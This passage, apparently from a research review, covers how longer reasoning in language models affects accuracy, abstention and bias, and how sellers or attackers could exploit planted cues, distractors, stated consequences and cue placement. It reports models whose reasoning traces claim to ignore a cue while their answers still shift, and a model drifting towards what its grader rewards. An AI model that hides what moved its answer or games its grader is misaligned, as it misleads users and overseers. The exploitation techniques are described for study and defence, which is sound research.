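Small declines can also appear on hard problems without planted distractors. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two older open models to think for a set length by adding "Wait" whenever one tried to stop early. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. That drop is about half a problem out of 60, far smaller than the earlier gain.

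Zhou and colleagues also report that long thinking turned many correct answers into wrong ones, but their counts don't fit their accuracy figures. Beyond 12,000 tokens, they list 79 correct answers lost and 24 gained. That would be a net loss of 55 answers on 60 problems, yet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

A later study, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), found bigger losses across six models. It asked for an answer at successive points in each trace and compared accuracy at the end with accuracy at the best point. The models finished 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below their best, on average. Some of that gap is inevitable because the best point was chosen afterwards, and even random variation would put the highest accuracy above the last. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged, but the changes that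 did occur were increasingly for the worse.

### Distractors in longer documents

In real use, AI assistants read search results, old conversations and the output of other software, much of it irrelevant. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests, including science questions, competition mathematics and customer-service tasks. They tried random documents, unrelated chats and "hard negatives", passages that a language model wrote to look relevant without helping.

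All seven reasoning models tested did worse with distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with hard negatives. The researchers then ranked answers by length, as Gema and colleagues had. Without distractors, accuracy fell as answers got longer on two tests and rose on two others, but with hard negatives it fell on all four.

This extends the finding to more realistic tasks, but only when the models choose how long to think. Distractors could make the models get stuck more often, which would produce the same pattern even if the extra thinking did no harm.

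Training on noisy questions helped. With hard negatives, the small model Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It reached 33.4 when Lee and colleagues also rewarded the model for identifying useful information. Rewarding answers alone accounts for most of the gain in this comparison, though they describe its benefit as marginal. That fits the argument that training works against an error once the error lowers the model's reward.

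Reasoning models may also handle distractors better than ordinary models, even if some get worse as they think for longer. On mathematics problems with added distractors, *DAGGER* (2026) found that ordinary models lost up to 40.7 percentage points, while reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens, so an attacker may still be able to increase computing costs without changing the answer.

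### Newer models

Extra thinking can help a lot, make no difference or do harm, according to tests of newer models on different tasks from those Gema and colleagues used.

*CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images, gives the clearest example of longer thinking helping one model and hurting another. On the same 200 questions, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but reduced that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress in transparent materials. There were only ten questions of each type, so the drop amounts to two questions and could easily be chance.

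Longer thinking also has mixed effects on language tasks. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on the situation. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest setting, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each got worse at one of the increases in effort, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro varied by less than 0.025 across all their settings. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1% and 59.8% on questions about office documents at four depths of thinking.

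Thinking longer helps little when the model lacks the information it needs. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test, raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to the maximum increased the cost nearly a hundredfold but improved accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 didn't improve its accuracy. The models failed to get the right details from the image, so they had little to reason about.

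Among newer tests, *DecoyCount* (2026), in which models count things in images that contain a decoy, is the most like the counting task. It compared a neutral prompt with a general instruction to try harder and a warning about the specific trap.

| Model and type of decoy | Neutral prompt | Try harder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, duplicates | 26% | 25% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra, misleading text | 52% | 64% | 76% |
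| Gemini 3.8 Flash, duplicates | 50% | 48% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, misleading text | 30% | 41% | 53% |

GPT-6 Astra could evidently count correctly in many of the images with duplicates when told what to look for. A general request for effort didn't help it find the trap. This is a problem when someone plants decoys, because the user may not know what to warn the model about. However, the experiment varied the instructions, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of longer thinking.

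A higher average score can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that AI agents often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next with the same settings. Running each task several times at each effort level would separate chance failures from those caused by higher effort.

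### Questions that can't be answered

A dog owner asks how much prednisone to give, saying that the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. A good assistant would ask for it or explain how to calculate the dose. Assuming a weight and giving a definite dose could do serious harm.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with missing facts, false premises or no known answer. The models were supposed to abstain by saying they didn't know, pointing out the problem or asking for more information.

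Reasoning models were worse than their non-reasoning counterparts at declining to answer questions that had no answer. In comparisons of a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3, and of s1.1 with Qwen 2.5, the reasoning models' rate of correct abstention was 24% lower on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where they were better at answering the questions that had answers.

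As s1.1's thinking budget grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it answered more questions correctly, but it abstained just as often on one set of mathematics problems with missing facts and less often on another. The DeepSeek model followed a similar pattern, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reward used in reasoning training offers a simple explanation. Suppose the checker gives 1 point for a matching answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while answering "the weight is missing" earns nothing. If every training question has an answer, training never rewards the model for recognising an unanswerable one. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise suspect that the reward pushes models towards definite, confident answers. They also tested the Tülu 3 models after each stage of training and found that abstention got worse after the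 stage that rewarded checkable answers. This is the most direct evidence that reward-based training is responsible, since both reasoning models in the sibling comparison learned from written examples of reasoning instead.

Models often detect the problem but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

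Later work mostly confirms the weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning versions of models such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 tended to be worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions. Their reasoning traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, even though the models often identified the missing information early.

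*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) used instructions to vary how much models reasoned. Models recognised that a question had no definite answer 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, 66.5% with the shortest reasoning and 62.1% with the longest. Even short reasoning caused most of the drop, and requests for longer reasoning caused the rest. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed.

A seller can easily exploit this weakness by leaving a delivery charge out of a quote. If the buyer's assistant tends to give a definite total anyway and assume that delivery is free, the omission makes the offer look cheaper without the seller making a false statement.

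Kirichenko and colleagues got both reasoning and ordinary models to abstain more often by using a system prompt that described when not to answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) proposes training that rewards models for requesting the missing fact or giving a conditional answer, and treats a bare refusal as second best. In the dog example, a conditional answer would be that the prescribed dose is 50 mg if she weighs 10 kg.

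### Are the extra errors predictable?

A model that becomes less accurate with more thinking isn't necessarily easier to exploit. As with the house valuations described earlier, a seller with only one chance needs to predict the direction of the error.

Hägele and colleagues measured how much of models' error came from random variation rather than bias. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Random variation made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, but longer answers to the same question varied more too.

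The random share of a model's error can grow even if its bias, the systematic part, stays the same. Suppose a model's average squared error is 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from random error. If longer thinking raises the random error to 9 and leaves the bias at 6, the random share rises from 40% to 60%, but anyone exploiting the bias gains as much as before.

Random error is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging 16 answers cut it to a sixteenth, but the bias stayed the same. A company can therefore reduce random error in a valuation by asking for several and averaging them, but it can't do this with an irreversible action, such as sending a payment.

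Their results come from tests with no cues planted to push the model in a particular direction. The failures that Gema and colleagues found do have known triggers, but some triggers give an attacker more control than others.

The grades task gives an exploiter the most control. If a model puts too much weight on sleep, a student who wants a higher predicted grade can report sleeping more. More thinking made this error larger and easier to steer in the models prone to it. Position bias also rose with trace length, and it lets whoever orders the options choose the direction of the error.

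The counting task may give an attacker less control. Adding irrelevant percentages can make Claude Opus 4 more likely to miscount, but Gema and colleagues measured how often the models were wrong, not whether they kept giving the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers vary, a supplier could use distractors to disrupt an automated invoice check, but would struggle to get a particular total approved. Asking the same question 30 times at each thinking budget, as Hägele and colleagues did, would show whether the wrong answers cluster around one number.

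## Does reasoning correct a first leaning or justify it?

Reasoning usually corrects a reasoning model's wrong first guess when a calculation can settle the question. But when the answer depends on assumptions the model is free to adjust, it often ends up where it was already leaning, and sometimes further in that direction.

### Two accounts of a long trace

Suppose an assistant's first impression is that a house is worth $320,000, but sales of similar houses suggest $300,000. If reasoning corrects first impressions, the assistant will lower its estimate. If reasoning justifies them, it will look for reasons this house is worth more than the others, such as a large garden, and stop once it has enough to support $320,000.

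| | If reasoning corrects | If reasoning justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Depends little on the first guess | Stays close to the first guess or the preferred answer |
| When the model stops | When its answer passes a check | When it reaches an answer it favours |
| Effect of an irrelevant cue | Shrinks during the trace | Lasts or grows during the trace |
| Content of the trace | Weighs evidence on both sides | Mostly supports one side, and may omit what moved the answer |

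When a model's first guess conflicts with the evidence, its reasoning trace should be longer whether it uses the extra text to check the guess or to find reasons to return to it. Trace length alone therefore can't show which the model is doing.

### How a first guess lengthens reasoning

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, measured first guesses by making reasoning models answer without thinking. They compared 64 of these direct answers per question with the answer the model gave after reasoning. They calculated the direct answers' average distance from the final answer for numerical questions, and the share that differed from it for multiple-choice questions.

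They then split the questions in half by the size of this conflict. The last column below shows how much longer the traces were in the half with more conflict.

| Task and model | First guess right | Right after reasoning | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 32% |
| Counting letters, 14B version | 17.3% | 73.3% | 30% |
| Logic questions, DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 54.0% | 42% |
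| Logic questions, 14B version | 24.9% | 27.2% | 21% |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 24% |
| AIME 2024, 14B version | 0% | 63.3% | 43% |

The models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether the conflict between their initial guess and their reasoning was large or small, so most of the extra text came after they already had an answer. This is evidence against the explanation that hard questions produce both worse guesses and longer traces. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 first guessed that "strawberry" contains two r's, then correctly counted three but kept doubting the result.

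Two experiments on the 14B version tested whether the first guess causes the extra reasoning. In the first, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer, then let it continue. The rest of the trace became 31 to 54% shorter, while accuracy hardly changed on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks. Some of this shortening would happen whatever the first guess was, because the model can't recheck a question that is no longer in the prompt. Deleting the question also narrowed the difference between high-conflict and low-conflict questions, from 43% to 13% on AIME 2024, which is better evidence that the first guess causes the extra reasoning.

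The second experiment planted a first guess by training the model on 50 rewordings of a statement about one letter-counting question. The model then had to answer that question. For comparison, it was trained on statements about other questions.

| Planted statement | Average trace, comparison → planted | Accuracy, comparison → planted |
|---|---|---|
| False | 356 → 455 tokens | 89.5% → 83.4% |
| True | 601 → 412 tokens | 67.0% → 76.6% |

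A wrong first guess therefore causes longer reasoning, at least in this model and task. Accuracy is more relevant to exploitation. After 50 repetitions of a wrong answer, the model still got 83% of the questions right, which is strong evidence of correction, although in this task it can spell out the word and count. It is also unclear from the accuracy figures whether the additional errors matched the planted answer, as someone exploiting the model would need them to.

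### When the model prefers one answer

*Value Leakage* tested a harder case for correction, in which the model has a reason to prefer one answer and no way to check it. Models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate figure, but added that an estimate above a certain threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, and one below it a donation to a bad cause. Another version swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when the prompt didn't mention a bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the "good" side about half the time. The bias score is

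bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

The score is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model that always triggers the good donation. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. The lower score may mean that GPT-5.6 corrects itself better, or only that it has a weaker preference for the donation.

One trace from Claude Opus 4.6 looks very much like justification. The model was estimating the total number of spots on giraffes, and a good cause would receive the money from a bet if the estimate was below 40 million. The model wrote that it should ignore the bet, then estimated 54 million, followed by 52.6, 48 and 41 million. It first assumed slightly fewer giraffes, then fewer and fewer spots on each one, and stopped when the estimate reached 36 million.

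Anyone who can mention a consequence in the prompt could exploit this bias. A seller might write that a valuation above $310,000 will fund a donation to a children's hospital. The consequence does not have to be charitable, since bias was at or near its highest when an estimate on the wrong side meant the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

### Why less bias in longer traces doesn't show that thinking helps

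In most of these models, answers with longer reasoning traces were less biased. This doesn't prove that reasoning corrects the bias, because the same pattern can arise even if thinking makes the bias worse.

At its maximum reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the good side 92% of the time when its first estimate was on that side, and 48% of the time when it was on the bad side. Most models also reasoned for longer after a bad-side start. If 100 runs were split evenly between the two starts, and the bad-side starts were the longer runs, 46 of the 50 shorter runs would end on the good side, compared with 24 of the 50 longer ones.

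| Runs | End on the good side | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 short runs that start on the good side | 46 | 0.84 |
| 50 long runs that start on the bad side | 24 | −0.04 |
| All 100 | 70 | 0.40 |

The first estimates were evenly split, with an overall bias of 0, and thinking raised it to 0.40. The short runs ended heavily biased. The long runs ended with a bias near zero, but only because their first estimates were on the bad side and thinking moved about half of them to the other side.

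The model abandoned 48% of its first estimates on the bad side of the threshold and 8% of those on the good side. If it had stuck to its first estimate, it would have kept both kinds about equally often. Part of the difference may arise because long traces tended to start closer to the threshold, where a small revision is enough to cross it.

In every model, the bias grew between the first estimate in a reasoning trace and the final answer. In some models, this happened only because the estimates became less scattered, so the same lean put more answers on the good side of the threshold. In Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning, the lean itself grew. The gap between its typical estimates under the two versions of the bet rose from 8% to 24% of the threshold.

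However, raising the effort setting reduced bias in the Claude models. The researchers chose the setting, so the model's first estimate can't explain that result. This may be consistent with the opposing evidence if a higher setting changes how a model reasons from the start, as well as how long it continues.

### What the trace leaves out

Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for the good donation. Claude models more often wrote that they were ignoring the bet, even when it had affected their estimates. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) studied a similar problem, in which models follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Recent models often ignore such hints, which makes hint tests less informative, but *Value Leakage* found misleading reasoning traces in all the frontier models it tested.

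Classifiers can detect a leaning before the model writes anything. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations to predict when a model would adopt a hinted answer and justify it without mentioning the hint. Classifiers run before the reasoning began predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole trace. This fits the view that reasoning justifies a first leaning, though early prediction doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no influence on the answer.

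### Thinking can create disagreements as well as resolve them

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* tested three models with 32 billion parameters on predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a credit card. Each person appeared in two descriptions that differed only in sex or race. The table counts the pairs by whether the two predictions agreed.

| | Agree with thinking | Disagree with thinking |
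|---|---|---|
| Agree without thinking | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Disagree without thinking | 620 | 68 |

Thinking resolved 90% of the original disagreements but turned 9% of the original agreements into disagreements. Because agreements initially outnumbered disagreements by 59 to 1, the overall rate of disagreement rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. Thinking created more than five disagreements for each one it resolved, but this ratio depends heavily on how rare disagreement was at the start.

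Thinking reduced the average gap between the two predicted probabilities from 0.14 to 0.02 in the pairs it resolved, and increased it from 0.02 to 0.84 in the pairs it split. The models became more confident in both cases, so a reader who took confidence as a sign of careful reasoning would trust both results equally.

Most of the new disagreements didn't consistently favour one group. When Qwen3-32B predicted income, it gave the higher income to the man in 186 of them and to the woman in 176. This treatment is arbitrary, but nobody could exploit it by changing the stated sex. The exceptions were mainly in the predictions of reoffending. QwQ-32B predicted reoffending for 269 defendants only when they were described as not white, and for 82 only when they were described as white.

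Changing a neutral detail would help to interpret these results, because any small edit can send a long trace in a new direction.

### Second-guessing and stereotypes

Reasoning can also drift away from a correct first answer. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BIASTRACE*, studied questions that tempt a model to rely on a stereotype. For example, a model might read about a poor person and a rich person and be asked which one uses drugs. The text gives no evidence, so the right answer is "unknown".

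Only 0.72% of about 125,000 reasoning traces from two Qwen3 models ended in a wrong answer that matched the stereotype. Repeated second-guessing was the strongest predictor of these answers. The rate reached about 30% when second-guessing occurred together with an assumption or outside claims about a social group. Openly stereotyping language was not a significant predictor overall, but it did predict these answers on questions where the text left the answer open. A monitor that checks only for offensive wording would therefore miss many of these traces.

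*Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* found that traces with three or more changes of direction, marked by words such as "Wait", did much worse on ambiguous questions, and that failed traces often repeated a stereotype or invented details. Yet turning reasoning off in two small models cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points and increased bias. The second-guessing may reflect indecision rather than cause the errors, since a model that is undecided between "unknown" and the stereotype will go back and forth more in either case. On these questions, the model can check whether the text supports an answer, which it can't do when it predicts a stranger's income.

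Strong first beliefs can also shorten reasoning. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested three ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured belief strength by how concentrated a model's answer probabilities were before it reasoned. When the belief was strong, the model wrote less and devoted more of its text to the answer it favoured and less to ruling out the others. It also usually kept its original answer, and tended to do so even when that answer was wrong.

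This is compatible with the longer traces that Dang's team found. A strong belief may shorten reasoning when nothing contradicts it, and lengthen reasoning when a calculation gives a different answer. Written reasoning raised OLMo 2's accuracy from 24% to 53% on algebra questions, where a calculation can contradict the belief. On common-sense questions, it lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 71% to 69%.

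### Training a model to ignore a cue

If models make errors because they haven't learned what to ignore, training them to ignore it should help even without longer thinking. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not a reasoning model.

1. The model answers a question that contains no cue, and the researchers save its reasoning.
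2. They add a cue to the question, such as a user suggesting a randomly chosen option.
3. They train the model to give the saved reasoning in response to the version with the cue.

The method teaches consistency rather than accuracy, so nobody has to know the right answer. The table shows the percentage-point increase in biased answers caused by each cue, except for "Are you sure?" and answer order, where it shows how often the answer changed. The control model trained on its own answers to questions without cues.

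| Cue | Original | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrongly labelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training cut the bias from users' suggestions by 86% on new tasks, and cut the biases from cues not used in training by an average of 37%. Some of that reduction came from the additional training itself. Compared with the control, the biases from those other cues fell by about 28% on average.

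The training didn't reduce the effect of answer order or make answers more consistent when the researchers reworded a question. Chua and colleagues suggest that the order effect is harder to reduce because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. Every list has some order, so there is no neutral version for the model to copy.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared training a model to keep its outputs the same with training it to keep its internal activations the same. Output training protected better against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), while activation training had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applied consistency training to Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model,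 using a teacher that is given the plain question and a student that is given a prompt in which a user promotes a wrong answer.

The most serious objection is that these methods may teach models to ignore good advice too. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of the training on two small models that answered directly. Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. All the training cues came before the question. When the cue came at the end of the prompt instead, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence, so an attacker could recover much of the effect by moving the cue there.

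Using the right answers to adjust one method's training targets didn't solve the problem and mostly weakened the training against both kinds of suggestion. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time and rewarded only correct answers. Their models still performed well when the hint was right. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues described in the first section, a tiny model trained with hints that were also right half the time learned to follow almost all of them. This may be because a model has to be able to solve the questions itself before this reward can teach it when to reject a hint.

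### Computation, or knowing what to ignore?

In some cases, models clearly need more computation. DeepSeek-R1, for example, can often work out the answer to a competition problem that it can't guess. But consistency training reduced GPT-3.5's bias without teaching it any new way to solve the questions, which suggests that other cases have a different problem.

Recognising an irrelevant cue doesn't always stop it from influencing a model's answer. In the giraffe estimates, most models identified the donation note as an attempt to influence them, and the Claude models often wrote that they would ignore it, but their estimates still moved. Adding "Don't give a biased answer" reduced the bias in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Nothing constrained the models' assumptions. Any figure from 300 to 450 spots per giraffe seemed plausible, so a model could reach either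 side of the threshold without making an obvious mistake.

More thinking should therefore help most when each step must fit something the model can't change, such as the letters in a word or the clues in a puzzle. The model has more freedom when valuing a house, because it chooses which sales to compare and how much to allow for the garden. The buyer can limit that freedom by choosing the comparison sales in advance, and can leave the seller's asking price and any promised donation out of the prompt until the model gives its estimate.

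## Does training on checkable problems improve choices that cannot be checked?

Training on checkable problems improves models' open-ended answers, but training models to score well with a learned judge of quality improves them considerably more. Better answers may be no less biased, and there is little direct evidence on whether either kind of training reduces exploitable errors. One large model became more inclined during its training to do whatever it predicted its grader would reward, so training on checkable problems may even add an error.

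### What an answer key can teach

Suppose an assistant is helping someone choose between two jobs. One pays $6,000 a year more but adds an hour of commuting on each of 250 working days, which works out to $24 per extra hour. Reasoning training should help with this part of the decision because it rewards models for finding the right calculation. In training, models often learn to check their work and consider alternatives, which might lead the assistant to notice that it forgot about tax, or that the person could ask to work from home.

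But no calculation shows whether an hour of this person's time is worth $24. The goal of a training problem is usually fixed in advance, such as finding x or making some code pass its tests. The model doesn't have to decide which goal to pursue or how much of one good thing to give up for another, so it isn't rewarded for making those decisions well. A recruiter who earns a commission on the better-paid job would do better to describe the commute as a chance to read than to dispute the $24, because the assistant might then put a lower value on the lost hour.

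### From mathematics to other tests

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than models trained to imitate written solutions.

To compare the two methods, the researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy was trained to reproduce solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the final answer was right.

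| Test | Before training | Imitated solutions | Rewarded for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
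| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The rewarded model improved on every test, although all its training questions were mathematical. Huan and colleagues found that reward training mainly made logical connectives such as "But" and "So" more likely, while imitation also affected many words that had nothing to do with the task. This fits the idea that rewards strengthen general habits of reasoning.

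The improvement outside reasoning tasks is less broad than the summary measure suggests. This measure is the average proportional gain on a group of tests divided by the average proportional gain in mathematics, and it is 29% for the non-reasoning tests. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA, a test of questions about conversations, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The other three scores rose by between 0.8 and 6.3 points. Some of the very low scores probably also reflect answers in the wrong format, which training can fix without improving the model's judgment.

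These results complicate some comparisons in earlier sections. The 14B version of DeepSeek-R1, which made less consistent moral choices, and the 70B version, which was worse at declining unanswerable questions, both learned by imitation. Some of their weaknesses may come from imitation rather than from rewards for correct answers.

### Separating the questions from the reward

All of Huan's tests had an answer key. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on open-ended requests. Developers usually train models on mathematics with a checker and on conversation with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score a whole answer. A difference between a model trained on mathematics and one trained on conversation could therefore come from the questions or the reward. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately.

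They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run, keeping the algorithm and nearly all other settings the same. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), open-ended chat requests, or a mixture. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a small model compared answers to the web questions with reference answers. The reward model had no access to reference answers.

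The last two columns below show how often another language model, Qwen2-72B, preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval adjusts for answer length.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
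| Web questions, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

In mathematics and code, neither the prompts nor the reward made much difference. The model trained only on chat did about as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics with a checker. Mathematics training had a small advantage on the hardest competition problems. It raised the AIME score from 7.7 to 14.3, while chat training raised it to 11.7.

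Training on mathematics with a checker improved open-ended answers a lot, but less than training on chat with a reward model did. It produced about 70% of the Arena-Hard gain and 45% of the AlpacaEval gain. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many questions, scored only 65.0 on Arena-Hard and 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Using a reward model on mathematics prompts also added little, perhaps because good answers to a mathematics problem differ less than good answers to an open-ended request.

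The pattern was the same in Qwen3-8B-Base. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 45.6 to 69.0 after training on mathematics with a checker, and to 85.1 after training on chat with a reward model. The two versions scored 82.4 and 81.0, respectively, on MATH500. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the 4B models' answers, chat training's Arena-Hard lead over mathematics training shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7.

The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained the 4B model on chat first and then on mathematics problems with a checker, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, with no comparable drop on Arena-Hard. The reverse order gave the best MATH500 score (83.2) and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3, but an AlpacaEval score of only 48.8.

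Part of the improvement may come from the models learning to use abilities they already had. The starting models had not yet been trained as assistants, and training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised the 4B model's HumanEval score from 58.5 to 83.5. A model that already works as an assistant might gain less.

The experiment did not test for bias. The researchers measured which answers a judge preferred, not whether an irrelevant cue could change them, and they ran the models without thinking mode. A model could write a much better recommendation about the two jobs and still be swayed by the recruiter's description. Training with a reward model might make this worse if the reward model has learned to favour the same kind of cue. Yin and colleagues warn that training models to satisfy a reward model can amplify social biases in its preference data.

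### How measurement can exaggerate the gains

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that training on checkable problems works but that many published gains are overstated. One reason is that researchers sometimes give the trained model more attempts than the original. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so extra attempts alone can look like a large improvement. Other gains may come from test questions that were in the training data.

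Extra attempts are much less useful when a choice cannot be checked. A program with an answer key can pick the one correct solution out of eight, but someone with eight recommendations about a job has no such way to tell which is best, so they depend on the quality of a typical answer. Training that makes good answers more frequent would therefore help, even if the original model could already produce them occasionally.

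But training can also make a bad answer more frequent. Tu and colleagues describe evidence that it can narrow a model's outputs towards an already dominant pattern, and other evidence that longer, carefully designed training broadens what a model can do. Suppose a model values a $300,000 house at $320,000 in 60% of its answers and at $280,000 in the rest. If training on other problems made it answer $320,000 every time, a seller could exploit it more easily. For judgment questions, this is a hypothesis, because the evidence on narrowing comes mainly from tasks with right answers.

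Trained models also attempt more questions, which can hide an increase in wrong answers. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63 unanswered. On the questions both attempted, each was about 17% accurate. A version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 76 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. The results were better for DeepSeek-R1, which left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, and was more accurate and better calibrated on the questions both attempted.

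Another weakness of open-ended tests is that they usually rely on a second model as the judge. Tu and colleagues report that small changes in the set-up, such as the order of the options, can move scores by as much as the reported gains. Yin's use of a second judge helps, but two judges can share a preference.

### Do biases come from pretraining?

If models pick up their biases before reasoning training begins, rewards for right answers may not remove them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where 32 cognitive biases come from. They fine-tuned two models with different pretraining, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own instruction sets and each other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, then checked whether biases were more similar between models with the same pretraining or between models with the same instructions.

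Pretraining mattered more than instructions for the models' bias scores. The researchers measured how well each grouping fitted those scores, from 0 (no clear grouping) to 1 (tight, separate groups). Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instructions 0.028. Both figures are low, so neither factor fully explains the pattern. Grouping by pretraining also worked better in models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

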